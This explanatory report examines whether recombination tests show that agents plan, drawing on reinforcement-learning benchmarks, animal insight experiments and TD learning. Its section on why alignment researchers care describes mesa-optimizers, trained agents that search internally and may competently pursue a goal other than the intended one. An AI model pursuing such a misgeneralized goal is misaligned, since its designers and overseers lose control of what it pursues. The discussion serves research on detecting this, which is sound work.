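# Testing whether agents plan by asking them to combine familiar subgoals in new ways

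## What is a recombination test, and why might it reveal planning?

A recombination test checks whether an agent that has learned several tasks separately can combine them in a way it never met in training. Researchers give such tests to programs that move through simulated mazes, to robot arms and to language models. They do this partly because nobody can demonstrate every combination of jobs that a household robot will face, and partly to learn how the agent chooses its actions. Success on a new combination suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent is planning, which means working out on the spot what leads to what. Failure suggests that it is replaying memorised routines, but doesn't prove that either.

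Suppose researchers train an agent in a gridworld, a simulated room laid out in squares. The agent fetches a key and then opens a locked door on some levels and a locked chest on others. A key fits only a lock of its own colour. After many thousands of levels, the agent almost never fails at either task. On the test level, it must open a red door, but the red key is inside a blue glass chest and the only key on the floor is blue.

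An agent that plans can reason backwards. The red door needs the red key, the red key is in the blue chest, the blue chest needs the blue key, and the blue key is on the floor. So it takes the blue key, opens the chest, takes the red key and opens the door. In the textbook contrast, an agent with stored routines sees a door and a key, does what has always worked, and takes the blue key to the red door. But a different stored rule, "pick up any key in reach and use it on whatever it fits", would solve the level without looking ahead.

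BabyAI, which the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains, is a set of gridworld levels with written instructions, and some of its levels are much like this. In *Key In Box*, the instruction is only "open the door", and the key is in a box in the same room.

### Agents, skills and stored routines

An agent is any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formalism, in which an environment has states, actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. An agent that plans also has a policy,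 since a policy specifies only what an agent does in each state, not how it arrives at the choice.

A subgoal is an intermediate state or event that the agent brings about on the way to a final goal, such as holding the red key. A skill is a learned behaviour that achieves one subgoal from some set of starting states. Researchers usually formalise a skill as an "option", which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by three components: the states where the skill can begin, the policy it follows while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The starting states matter most for recombination. "Open the red door" works only if the agent already holds the red key, so the skill before it must end with the agent holding that key. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on such skills, describes an algorithm called skill chaining that is designed to make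 each skill end where the next can begin. It learns the last skill first, then makes that skill's starting region the subgoal for the skill before it, and continues backwards until the chain reaches the agent's starting point. Agents that learned their skills separately have no such guarantee, and they often fail at the handoff, when one skill ends and the next must take over.

An agent searches, or plans, when it computes the consequences of candidate action sequences at the time of acting and uses them to choose a sequence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar working definition, in which the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The alternative is a cached policy, where associations or values stored during training determine the agent's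 behaviour and it compares no plans when it acts. Psychologists distinguish plans from habits in the same way. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* likens the habitual system to a look-up table of values, which takes little computation to consult but can't adjust to a changed environment until the agent has experienced the consequences. Carrying the blue key to the red door would be a "slip of action", which *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes as the typical error when stored values are out of date.

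The thousands of training levels usually come from procedural generation, in which a program draws each level at random from a numerical seed. In OpenAI's Procgen games, for example, the standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range that the program can produce. A new seed gives a new layout, but that layout may well contain only combinations the agent has met many times, so this protocol doesn't necessarily test recombination. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on seeds alone because a researcher who can choose only the seed can't directly control what differs between training and test. They recommend combining random generation with factors that the researcher can set by hand.

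### What the test holds out

The formal version is short. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, write a task as a tuple (l₁, …, lₙ) with one entry for each subtask. E_total is the set of all valid tuples, E_train is the set that appears in training, and the test items are what remains:

E_ood = E_total \ E_train

("ood" stands for "out of distribution".) In their experiments, every value of every entry occurs in at least one training tuple, so a failure cannot come from a subtask instruction that the agent never encountered.

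The number of possible combinations quickly exceeds what training data can cover. Five subgoals, each used once, have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Ten have 3,628,800, and recording them all at one minute per demonstration would take almost seven years. But a single training order contains all five subgoals and leaves 119 orders for the test. If the researcher also wants each subgoal to occur in each position, five well-chosen orders are enough, and 115 remain.

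Requiring only that every part appear in training is a weak condition, because results depend heavily on how much else the training set covers. In one task from Wang and colleagues, a simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, giving 64 combinations. Success on the held-out combinations was 0.83% with four combinations in training, 23.93% with eight, and 82.29% with sixteen, although the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Their analysis suggests why. They show that the extra error at test time is at most a constant times the sum of three mismatches between training and test: in how often each subtask occurs, in which subtasks occur together, and in the situations and actions that a given instruction leads to. Including every part in training addresses only the first mismatch. A score on a recombination test therefore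 means little unless researchers also report which combinations the agent trained on.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, describe each item as a set of primitives and a rule that combines them. Training and test share no combination, but they add the condition that every primitive and every rule in the test must have occurred in training. In their example, a model trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and must then produce the right actions for "jump twice and turn left". The key-and-chest level breaks this condition if every chest in training was empty. The agent would then have had no chance to learn that it can take things out of a chest, so it could not use that fact however well it planned. A fair version would put coins or balls in the training chests.

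The degree to which a test puts familiar parts into unfamiliar wholes can also be measured. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) calls the parts atoms and the wholes compounds, and proposes splitting the data so that the training and test sets have atom distributions as similar as possible and compound distributions as different as possible. It measures the overlap between the two sets by summing pᵅq¹⁻ᵅ over all atoms or all compounds, where p is an item's frequency in training and q its frequency in the test. For atoms, α is 0.5, which rewards a close match of frequencies. For compounds, α is 0.1, which makes the result depend much more on whether a compound occurred in training than on how often. For example, a compound that makes up one hundredth of the training data contributes a factor of 0.01⁰·¹, about 0.63, whereas α = 0.5 would give 0.1.

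The general name for success on such splits is compositional generalization, or systematic generalization: the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts.

### Four kinds of novelty

"New combination" covers several different demands, and an agent can meet one and fail another.

| What is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Open the chest, then the door | Open the door, then the chest |
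| The pairing | Chest then door; lamp then drawer | Chest then drawer |
| The length | Chains of two subgoals | Chains of three |
| The object of a familiar skill | Pick up the ball; push the crate | Pick up the crate |

Benchmarks often mix different kinds of recombination. *MESA* (2026), a test suite for robot manipulation, includes longer chains such as "put the fish and garlic in the pan" for policies trained only on one-item versions. Other tasks combine a new pairing with a longer chain by asking the robot to open something, put an object in it and close it again, when training included opening and closing but never both in one task. "Put the apple on the plate" only applies a familiar skill to a new object, since in training the apple went onto a tray and cheese went onto the plate. One task seems designed specifically to detect stored routines by asking the robot to put a cup in the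 left side of a dish drainer after training on the right side.

Length should be considered separately from other kinds of novelty, because a longer chain of steps is harder even when nothing about it is conceptually new. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will complete four in a row about 66% of the time if its errors are independent. *COGITAO* (2025), which studies visual reasoning on grids of coloured shapes, tests new pairings and greater length separately. Some of its tests use unseen pairs of transformations after training on other pairs, and others use triples after training on single transformations and pairs.

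Kirk and colleagues borrow terms from research on language that roughly match the table. Systematicity means recombining known parts and rules, as when an agent that can stack blocks builds a new configuration. Productivity means going beyond the length seen in training, for instance by building a taller tower. Substitutivity is the ability to swap in an equivalent component, such as a block of a new colour. Substitutivity is close to the bottom row of the table but slightly more demanding, because the colour itself may be new. In a strict recombination test, the agent has already encountered the object in another task. Otherwise, the test measures whether the agent can recognise an unfamiliar object.

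### Who supplies the order?

Each of the four rows can include both stated-order and unstated-order tests, and this distinction matters more for studying planning than the differences between the rows. A stated-order test lists the subgoals in sequence, while an unstated-order test gives the agent only the final goal, so the agent must work out the chain of subgoals itself.

RoboCombine, the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), is a clear case of stated order. A robot trained on single skills receives an instruction of the form "s₁, then s₂". The main measure is the share of attempts in which it completes both skills in the right order. The second is the share of attempts completing s₁ that go on to complete s₂. If 80 of 100 attempts complete s₁ and 20 complete both in order, the main measure is 20% and the second is 25%. BabyAI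 also has stated-order levels, including one documented by Farama Foundation whose instructions use "and" and "then" to join commands to go to various objects.

An agent can pass such a test with a simple loop. It reads the first command, runs the matching skill until it stops, then moves to the next command and repeats. The agent doesn't have to find or compare sequences of subgoals, because whoever wrote the instruction has already chosen one. Understanding the instruction and switching between skills may still be difficult, and the agent may need to plan a route around a wall within a single subgoal.

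*Key In Box* does require this, as long as the agent has not trained on that chain, because the instruction "open the door" mentions neither the box nor the key. An agent that has practised on a thousand boxes with keys in them can instead learn "open the box first" as another routine.

Some tests lie in between. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) give the agent a graph that lists subtasks, their rewards and what each one requires. To light a furnace, for example, it must first get firewood or coal. The graph doesn't specify the sequence, and the agent has to collect as much reward as it can before time runs out. Sometimes the agent can earn more reward overall by completing a subtask with a negative reward, because many others depend on it. The test graphs all differ from those in training. Although the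 problem seems well suited to search, Sohn and colleagues built their agent to solve it without any explicit search, and report that it succeeds. Withholding the order means the agent has to find the chain of subtasks itself, but success doesn't show how it does so.

In a smaller example from Wang and colleagues, a robot must place two objects in separate containers, one after the other, but the instruction doesn't name the container for the first object. The robot has to choose one that the second object will not need.

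### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made whether a trained network searches a central question in the field. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They stress that whether a system is an optimizer is therefore "not a property of its input-output behavior". For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, since the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

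Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. If the trained network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. They give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happened to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects if it acquired the goal "reach something red". The second outcome is worrying because the agent's competence carries over to new situations but the intended goal does not. An agent that can recombine everything it has learned to pursue a wrong goal is a more serious concern than one that can only replay routines, which is more likely to fail harmlessly. A recombination test looks like an easy way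 to find out which kind of agent one has.

There is also an argument that training on varied tasks should produce search. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Building a network that can perform x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of these. Each instance then gets

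(P − f(x))/N + x

because training must spread its effort over all N instances, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever one it faces. With 1,000 bits and no internal search, ten instances get 100 bits each and a thousand instances get one bit each. As N grows, x comes to dominate. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, which it is. They add an argument from compression: a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of turns for one long maze, and training tends to favour compact solutions. They also expect pressure in the other direction if training penalises the time a network takes to compute, because stored heuristics are faster.

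John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) developed the case in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He describes general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. It is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can work on different goals. It is also recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento, and each of these is a smaller problem of the same type. A system that breaks problems down like this can use retargetable search even if it only ever has one final goal. The red door example has the same structure, with "get the red key" and then "open the blue chest" each becoming a separate problem. If trained agents contain this sort of machinery, they should be able to recombine familiar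 subgoals fairly easily.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, doubts that training favours networks that search internally, because search takes computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps. It looks for the best parameters within a fixed budget, say fifty serial steps and a set amount of memory, and the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". The compression argument would be strong only if training looked for the shortest program. Vendrov allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where no shortcut competes with search. Many recombination tests use such environments, so a positive result there might not carry over to agents trained elsewhere.

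The two then came closer to agreeing. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov wrote that general methods for generating heuristics, which Wentworth had described, were a strong reason to expect some form of inner search after all. Vendrov still held that the compression argument was wrong for current machine learning. Their remaining disagreement was partly about the word "search". Vendrov reserves it for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best one, while Wentworth means general problem-solving by any method. A behavioural test suits Wentworth's notion better, because an observer can see an agent accept new goals and reach them, but not how many candidates it considered.

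### The inference in both directions

An agent that succeeds at a combination of subgoals it never met in training cannot be replaying a stored routine for the whole combination, so it must have put the chain together while acting. This does not show that the agent searched, meaning that it compared where different chains would lead, because it could have built the chain piece by piece, with a rule for each situation. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks on mazes. They expected a network that searches to hold up better under changed conditions than one that relies on heuristics, but warned that sophisticated search and crude but sufficient heuristics can be hard to tell apart. *Searching for Search* (2022) similarly argues that success at problems that seem to need search should somewhat raise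 one's confidence that a network searches, but that only looking inside the network can settle the matter. Bush and colleagues looked inside an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and found plans.

An agent that fails a recombination test may still be able to search over its subgoals, because success takes more than finding the new chain. The agent must also see the objects correctly, have learned what its actions do, and carry out each step from wherever the previous one left it. For example, BabyAI comes with an expert program, the BabyAI bot, which Farama Foundation's *Optimal* describes as "a hard-coded planner", yet according to the notes on *Key In Box*, the bot cannot solve that level. Problems with execution can also cause failure, as may have happened in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their robot policy succeeded on 0.4% of held-out combinations, and on 54.7% after further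 training with a single demonstration per task. One demonstration is unlikely to have taught the robot to grasp and place. The policy probably had those skills already but could not call on the right one when the instruction was new.

Suppose an agent that searches would pass a given test 90% of the time and an agent with a cached policy would pass 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the agent searches, and a failure divides them by seven. If cached policies would pass 85% of the time instead, a pass barely changes the odds. If cached policies would pass 30% of the time but searchers only 35%, because the objects are hard to see or the handoffs are hard to manage, a failure barely changes them.

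## Can an agent chain familiar steps in a new order without planning?

Psychologists argued over this question long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler described chimpanzees solving problems they had not been taught to solve. In one, a banana hung out of reach and a wooden crate stood about 2.5 metres from the spot beneath it. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate most of the way to the banana, jumped from it and tore the fruit down. Köhler took the sudden, smooth solution as a sign of insight, which in this report's terms would be a form of planning.

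The American psychologist Clark Hull wanted to explain such feats with habits alone. According to Gondra (2009), Hull began work on a theory of behaviour after hearing a talk in January 1925 by Kurt Koffka, one of Köhler's allies in the Gestalt school, and devised its main mechanisms over the next two years. *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (Hull, 1934) set out part of the theory, and a 1935 paper applied it to habits that an animal had learned separately.

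In Hull's mechanism, an animal often eats at the end of some path, and fragments of eating, such as chewing or salivating, begin to occur while it is still on its way. These fragments produce sensations. Because the sensations are present whenever the animal is heading for food, they become a cue for every action that has led to food before. When the animal then sees food in a new situation, the fragments occur again, and their sensations trigger actions that it learned in quite different places. The animal first performs the strongest action that its surroundings allow, and the others follow as the situation changes. The resulting sequence can be new even though the animal has not compared any plans.

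### Pigeons that push boxes

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, adapted Köhler's box-and-banana problem for birds. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on things to reach other things, so the experimenters could control how the birds learned each skill. In some sessions, a pigeon learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot placed at random along the base of the chamber wall. In others, it learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above. The banana never appeared during the pushing lessons. The experimenters also left each pigeon alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped flying and jumping at it.

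In the test, the banana hung 41 cm above the floor, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. All three finished in under two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes. It spent the first 20 under bright lights installed for filming, and succeeded within four minutes of the experimenters dimming them.

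Epstein and colleagues explained the performance by what they called automatic chaining, in which each step produces the cue for the next. At first the banana and the box prompt competing behaviours, which looks like perplexity. The bird soon stops reaching for the banana because reaching is no longer rewarded. It now faces the box, much as it did when pushing was rewarded, so it pushes. Once the box is under the banana, the scene resembles the one in which climbing and pecking were rewarded, so the bird climbs and pecks. A controller that works through a stated list of commands also avoids search, but somebody has to write its list, whereas here the order comes from how each action changes what the bird sees.

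The behaviour of the control birds fits this account well. Two birds that had learned to climb and peck but not to push left the box where it was. Two others had learned to push the box without any target, and in the test they pushed it around, apparently aimlessly. After more than 14 minutes, one of these happened to stop with the box in the right place, then climbed up and pecked the banana. The box's position cued the second half of the chain, even though the bird had put it there by luck.

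Automatic chaining doesn't explain why the trained birds pushed the box *towards the banana*. Epstein and colleagues said the reason was unclear, but suggested that the birds treated the banana like the green spot because both had led to food. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot did not push it towards the banana until they had also learned to peck the banana. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Luciano trained two pigeons to push the box away from the spot. In the final test, one pushed it away from the banana and the other did not push it at all. An animal that pictured the box under the banana would have had no reason to push it away.

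The chains can be longer. In Epstein (1987), *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, one pigeon separately learned to peck a banana, climb onto a box, open a door and push a box towards targets. The experimenter then hung the banana out of reach and put the box behind the door, and the pigeon quickly combined the four behaviours. Rodrigues and colleagues cite similar results in rats, capuchin monkeys and crows.

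### Giving the pigeon a useless box

These experiments show that automatic chaining could produce the solution, but a pigeon that planned would have pushed the box to the same place. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, therefore looked for a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Cook and Fowler first had to reproduce the original result, which turned out to depend on how pushing was trained. Their first pigeon pushed the box for 20 minutes, often near the banana, but never stopped to climb onto the box. In training, food had arrived the moment the box touched the target dot, so the bird had probably learned to keep pushing until food came. Cook and Fowler added a two-second delay before the food and periods without the dot, when pushing earned nothing. After six such sessions, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and a second pigeon took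 166 seconds. In options terms, the pushing skill had lacked a proper rule for when to stop, so the bird failed to switch to climbing.

Next, Cook and Fowler taught pigeons to push two blue boxes to the dot. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal prongs on top that prevented a bird from standing on it. They then put both boxes in the arena with the banana out of reach. A bird that understood what the box was for should ignore the spiky one, whereas a bird whose behaviours simply chained together should push both, because pushing either had earned equal reward.

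Both pigeons pushed the useless box as well as the usable one. One pigeon, which had solved the one-box problem before, failed both of its two-box tests. In the first, it moved the useless box 138 cm and the usable one 108 cm. The other pigeon solved all three of its two-box tests, in 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 cm and the usable one 183 cm. When it had only the usable box, it took 24 seconds, and 92% of its movements brought the box closer to the banana. With both boxes present, between 53% and 75% of its movements of the usable box did so. Later training showed that this pigeon could easily tell the boxes apart by sight.

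A weakness of the experiment, however, is that the pigeons had practised standing only on boxes of other colours, never on the blue flat-topped one. A pigeon might be able to plan and still not know that this box would serve as a step. Cook and Fowler grant that practice on it might have helped, but reply that an animal that understands means and ends should not need so much direct experience. The results come from two birds, plus a third that showed little interest in either box, so the experiment is better evidence that pigeons do not recognise what a flat top is useful for than that they cannot plan at all.

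Rodrigues and colleagues ran a touchscreen version of the problem, in which pigeons steered a Pac-Man figure by pecking at direction markers. The birds learned to steer around barriers to a banana and, in separate lessons, to send the figure through portals to reach a green dot. Only three of the eight birds completed the training, and all three then solved puzzles that required using a portal to reach the banana, mostly with few wasted moves.

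The informative puzzle could be solved without the portals. One bird sent the figure through them 11 times over about four and a half minutes before going to the banana. The other two avoided the portals on their first attempt but got caught in the same loop on their second. This sort of mistake is expected if a portal is an attractive cue that triggers a practised response. A bird that compared routes would have gone straight to the banana.

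### Crows with the next step out of sight

In automatic chaining, the animal has to perceive the cue for each new step. When a problem is visible, the animal could also rely on an even simpler mechanism, immediate feedback. A bird that pulls a string and sees the food come nearer has a reason to pull again, and *Animal Cognition* (2013) suggests this may explain string-pulling that researchers once called insightful. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) likewise warned in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that several mechanisms can produce a sequence of tool uses.

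Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, used a wooden screen to divide each problem into compartments, so that a crow could not see into more than one at a time. In one version, the crow started with a short stick, and the food was on a platform that would release it only if a stone dropped on the platform. A tube in one compartment held a stone, and a tube in another held a longer stick. The crow had to use its short stick to fetch the stone and then take the stone to the platform. Since a stick works on either tube, the crow could not tell which tube to visit from the tool in its beak.

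Eleven crows began with this version. Four met the criterion of 16 correct trials out of 20 while making at most five errors, and one of them, Saturn, made none. Four more took up to 43 trials to meet it. The mirror-image version, in which a crow used a stone to get a stick, was harder. None of the three crows that started with it met the criterion within 40 trials.

A second experiment mixed these two versions with a shortcut version, in which the crow already held a stone and could take it directly to the food. Four of eight crows, not including Saturn, learned to handle the mixture, after 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials. Gruber and colleagues conclude that some crows form a plan before they move. In the 2018 trials, any visit in which a crow inspected a device without using its tool counted as an error. This rule was meant to rule out crows that walked around with a tool until they saw something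 to use it on.

This is good evidence against a chain in which every cue is visible, and it shows that the crows remembered what was behind the screen. It is weaker evidence that they compared sequences of actions. Before the experiments, the crows had learned to fetch the right tool from one of several compartments for a device they could not see, making about 31 errors on average. That training could have taught them a rule such as "if the food is on the platform, go to the stone". A crow following this rule would reach the correct tube, where the sight of a stone and the stick in its beak could prompt the remaining steps. The chain would then start from a remembered scene, but the crow would not need to work out where each route leads.

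A similar objection applies to the third experiment, in which one stone was in a tube and another was on a platform. Three crows that started with a stick scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20, and a bird guessing between two options would score 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. But the crows could have chosen correctly by following the rule "take a stick to a tube". The rule "take a stone to a platform" would have worked just as well in the mirror-image version, yet only one crow reached the criterion there within 60 trials, so the crows were not simply applying both rules.

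*The irreconcilability of insight* describes the worry, raised about such studies since Epstein's pigeons, that observers may be unable to tell insight from the products of associative learning. It argues that some animal cases withstand this objection. These experiments offer useful designs for testing artificial agents. For example, adding a familiar but useless object can distinguish an agent that follows cues from one that checks where they lead.

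### Joining trajectories during training

Researchers can write down exactly what an artificial agent stores. An agent that chains steps automatically needs only a response for each state and no information about later steps. Other agents store more and can make quite sophisticated choices without searching.

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) stores estimates of long-run reward and updates each from the estimate at the next state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard rule. After a move from state s to state s′ that earns reward R, the agent computes an error

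δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds a fraction of δ to its stored value V(s). Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For an agent that must choose between actions, it is convenient to store a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state and to use the highest Q available at s′ in place of V(s′).

Suppose training contains two recordings. In the first, an agent picks up a red key from the floor and puts it in a drawer, which gives no reward. In the second, an agent starts with the red key in hand and opens the red door, which gives a reward of 10. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose all values start at zero and each update sets a value equal to its target. The first pass through the drawer recording changes nothing. The door recording then sets the value of "open the door" to 10 in the state "holding the key". On the next pass through the drawer recording,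 picking up the key leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, so the value of picking up the key becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9.

At test time, the agent starts with the key on the floor. It compares the stored values, picks up the key because that action is worth 9, and then opens the door because that is worth 10. Neither recording contains this sequence. Researchers call it stitching when an agent reaches a goal by joining pieces of trajectories it experienced separately. The joining happened during training, when the update for one recording used a value learned from the other, so the agent only has to look up stored values when it acts.

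Unlike automatic chaining, stitching can also handle decoys. If a blue key lies beside the red one and no recording shows the blue key leading to reward, picking it up keeps a low value. An observer who saw the agent ignore the useless key and complete a sequence it had never seen whole might well conclude that it was looking ahead. Recombination tests therefore cannot ensure that an agent must plan just by keeping the whole sequence out of the training data, because overlapping pieces may already have given every step a suitable value.

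Goal-conditioned imitation is a simpler way to learn from the same recordings. It trains a network to output the action the recorded agent took in a given state, with a later state from the same recording as the goal. This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning. The network learns how to get from "holding the key" to "door open" from the door recording, and from "key on the floor" to "key in the drawer" from the drawer recording. No recording contains both "key on the floor" and "door open", so the network has no example of starting from the first with the second as its goal.

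Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) show in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that stitching is a form of combinatorial generalization. The agent sees many states and many goals in training, and is then tested on a state and a goal that never occurred in the same trajectory. They argue that there is no reason to expect methods based on supervised learning to do this, even with unlimited data and very large models, because more data of the same kind would still lack these pairs. Such methods failed to stitch on datasets the researchers built to test this.

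The proposed remedy is data augmentation, or adding artificial training examples. When two recordings pass through the same or a very similar state, this method attaches a goal from later in the second recording to an earlier state in the first. In the example, the network would then be trained on "key on the floor" with the goal "door open" and the correct answer "pick up the key". It could then pass the test with a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and no search. Whether an agent trained by imitation stitches therefore depends on both the agent and how its training examples paired states with goals.

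*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) examines whether TD learning deserves its reputation for stitching. One reason for doubt is that the example above relies on both recordings containing exactly the same state, "holding the key". Two camera images of a robot holding a key are never identical, so the value from one recording reaches the other only if the network treats the two images as alike. TD learning therefore also depends on generalization when there are too many states to store each one's value in a table.

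### Storing where one will end up

TD learning stores final values, so it has trouble when the rewards change. An agent can avoid this by storing its predictions about states separately from its knowledge of rewards. The successor representation does this with a table M, in which M(s,s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

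V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. In words, the agent multiplies how often it expects to be in each state by the reward there, and adds up the results.

An environment has two paths, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and the other states give no reward. If later rewards are not discounted, the row of M for state 1 has a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest, so V(1) = 10. By the same calculation, V(2) = 1. An agent that can choose where to start chooses state 1.

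The rewards then swap places, and the agent, starting only from states 3 and 4, learns that R(5) = 1 and R(6) = 10. The table M is still correct, because the paths have not changed. When the agent next chooses a starting state, the formula gives V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, so the agent switches to state 2, although it has never collected a large reward from there. A TD learner does not switch, because it has updated its values for states 3 and 4 but can update V(1) and V(2) only when it passes through states 1 and 2 again.

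In the other kind of change, the rewards stay the same but state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent again learns this by starting only from 3 and 4, so it corrects only those two rows of M. The row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so V(1) is still 10. The agent chooses state 1, moves to 3 and ends at 6 with a reward of 1. A planner stores single steps instead. It finds that 1→3→6 now gives a reward of 1 and 2→4→5 gives 10, so it chooses state 2.

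| Value given to starting at 1 / at 2 | Before any change | Rewards swapped | Paths rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 10 / 1 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 |
| TD learning | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 |
| Successor representation | 10 / 1 | 1 / 10 | 10 / 1 |
| Planner | 10 / 1 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 |

Whether the agent makes this mistake depends on where it has to choose. If it had to choose between starting at 3 and starting at 4, the successor representation would get the rerouted paths right, because its rows for 3 and 4 are up to date. A test of planning therefore needs to put the decisive choice before the part of the task that changed. Russek and colleagues also stress that the algorithms differ in kind, not in learning speed. The relevant evidence is the agent's first choice after the change, before it has had a chance to learn from the whole new path.

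The psychologist Edward Tolman tested rats in mazes using both kinds of change, and Russek and colleagues recast these experiments as gridworlds. The latent learning task changes the rewards. The agent explores a maze without reward and then learns where a reward has appeared. The detour task changes where actions lead by placing a barrier on the path the agent has learned.

The successor representation is also limited because M records only where the agent tends to go under its present policy, not everywhere it could go. If an agent has always turned left at a fork, M's row for the fork contains a 0 for the room on the right. If food then appears in that room, the formula multiplies the new reward by 0, so the agent has no reason to turn right. A held-out combination may require that turn. An agent that also stores single steps can repair M by computing the long-run predictions from them,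 but if it does this when it acts, it is planning by the definition used here.

### What people do, and what replay does for them

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people by contrasting the two changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, which closely follows the example. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In the next phase, they saw the sequences only from the second picture onward, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they said which of the two original first pictures they would rather start from.

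People adjusted their preferences in both cases, but more readily when the rewards had changed than when the sequences had. They would not have adjusted to the new sequences at all if they had used only a successor representation, and the two changes should have been about equally easy if they had always planned from single steps. The results suggest that people rely partly on stored predictions and partly on something more flexible. Researchers had traditionally taken success on either version as a sign of planning, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

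The more flexible part need not involve search at the time of choice. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which Russek and colleagues review, combines TD learning with offline replay. Between periods of acting, the agent recalls or simulates single steps and applies the TD rule to them as though they had just happened. Suppose the paths in the example have been rerouted and the agent has learned that state 3 is now worth 1. If it then replays the old step 1→3, V(1) falls from 10 to 1. Replaying 2→4 raises V(2) to 10. The agent can then choose the correct starting state by comparing two stored numbers.

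There is evidence that people do something like this. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned participants' brains during a task that required combining changed rewards with what they already knew, and found support for the idea that replay during rest helps. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, participants learned about a change of rewards just before a rest period. Only 14% of their most frequent moves after the rest were the same as before it, compared with 53% across other rest periods. Their new choices earned 71% of the available reward, compared with 60% for chance. Brain recordings during the rest showed signs of the sequences they later chose, although the measured effect was small.

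By a strict definition, an agent that relies on replay does not plan when it acts, because it did the work beforehand. But replay resembles planning, because it also joins single steps into a prediction about a path the agent has not taken. Whether a test can distinguish the two depends partly on when the agent learns its new goal. An agent that learns the goal an hour before it can act could succeed through replay. If it learns the goal only when it must choose, it cannot have replayed with that goal in mind, though earlier replay may have prepared it for many possible goals. If a trained network's parameters stay fixed during the test, replay that works by changing stored values can help only if it happened during training.

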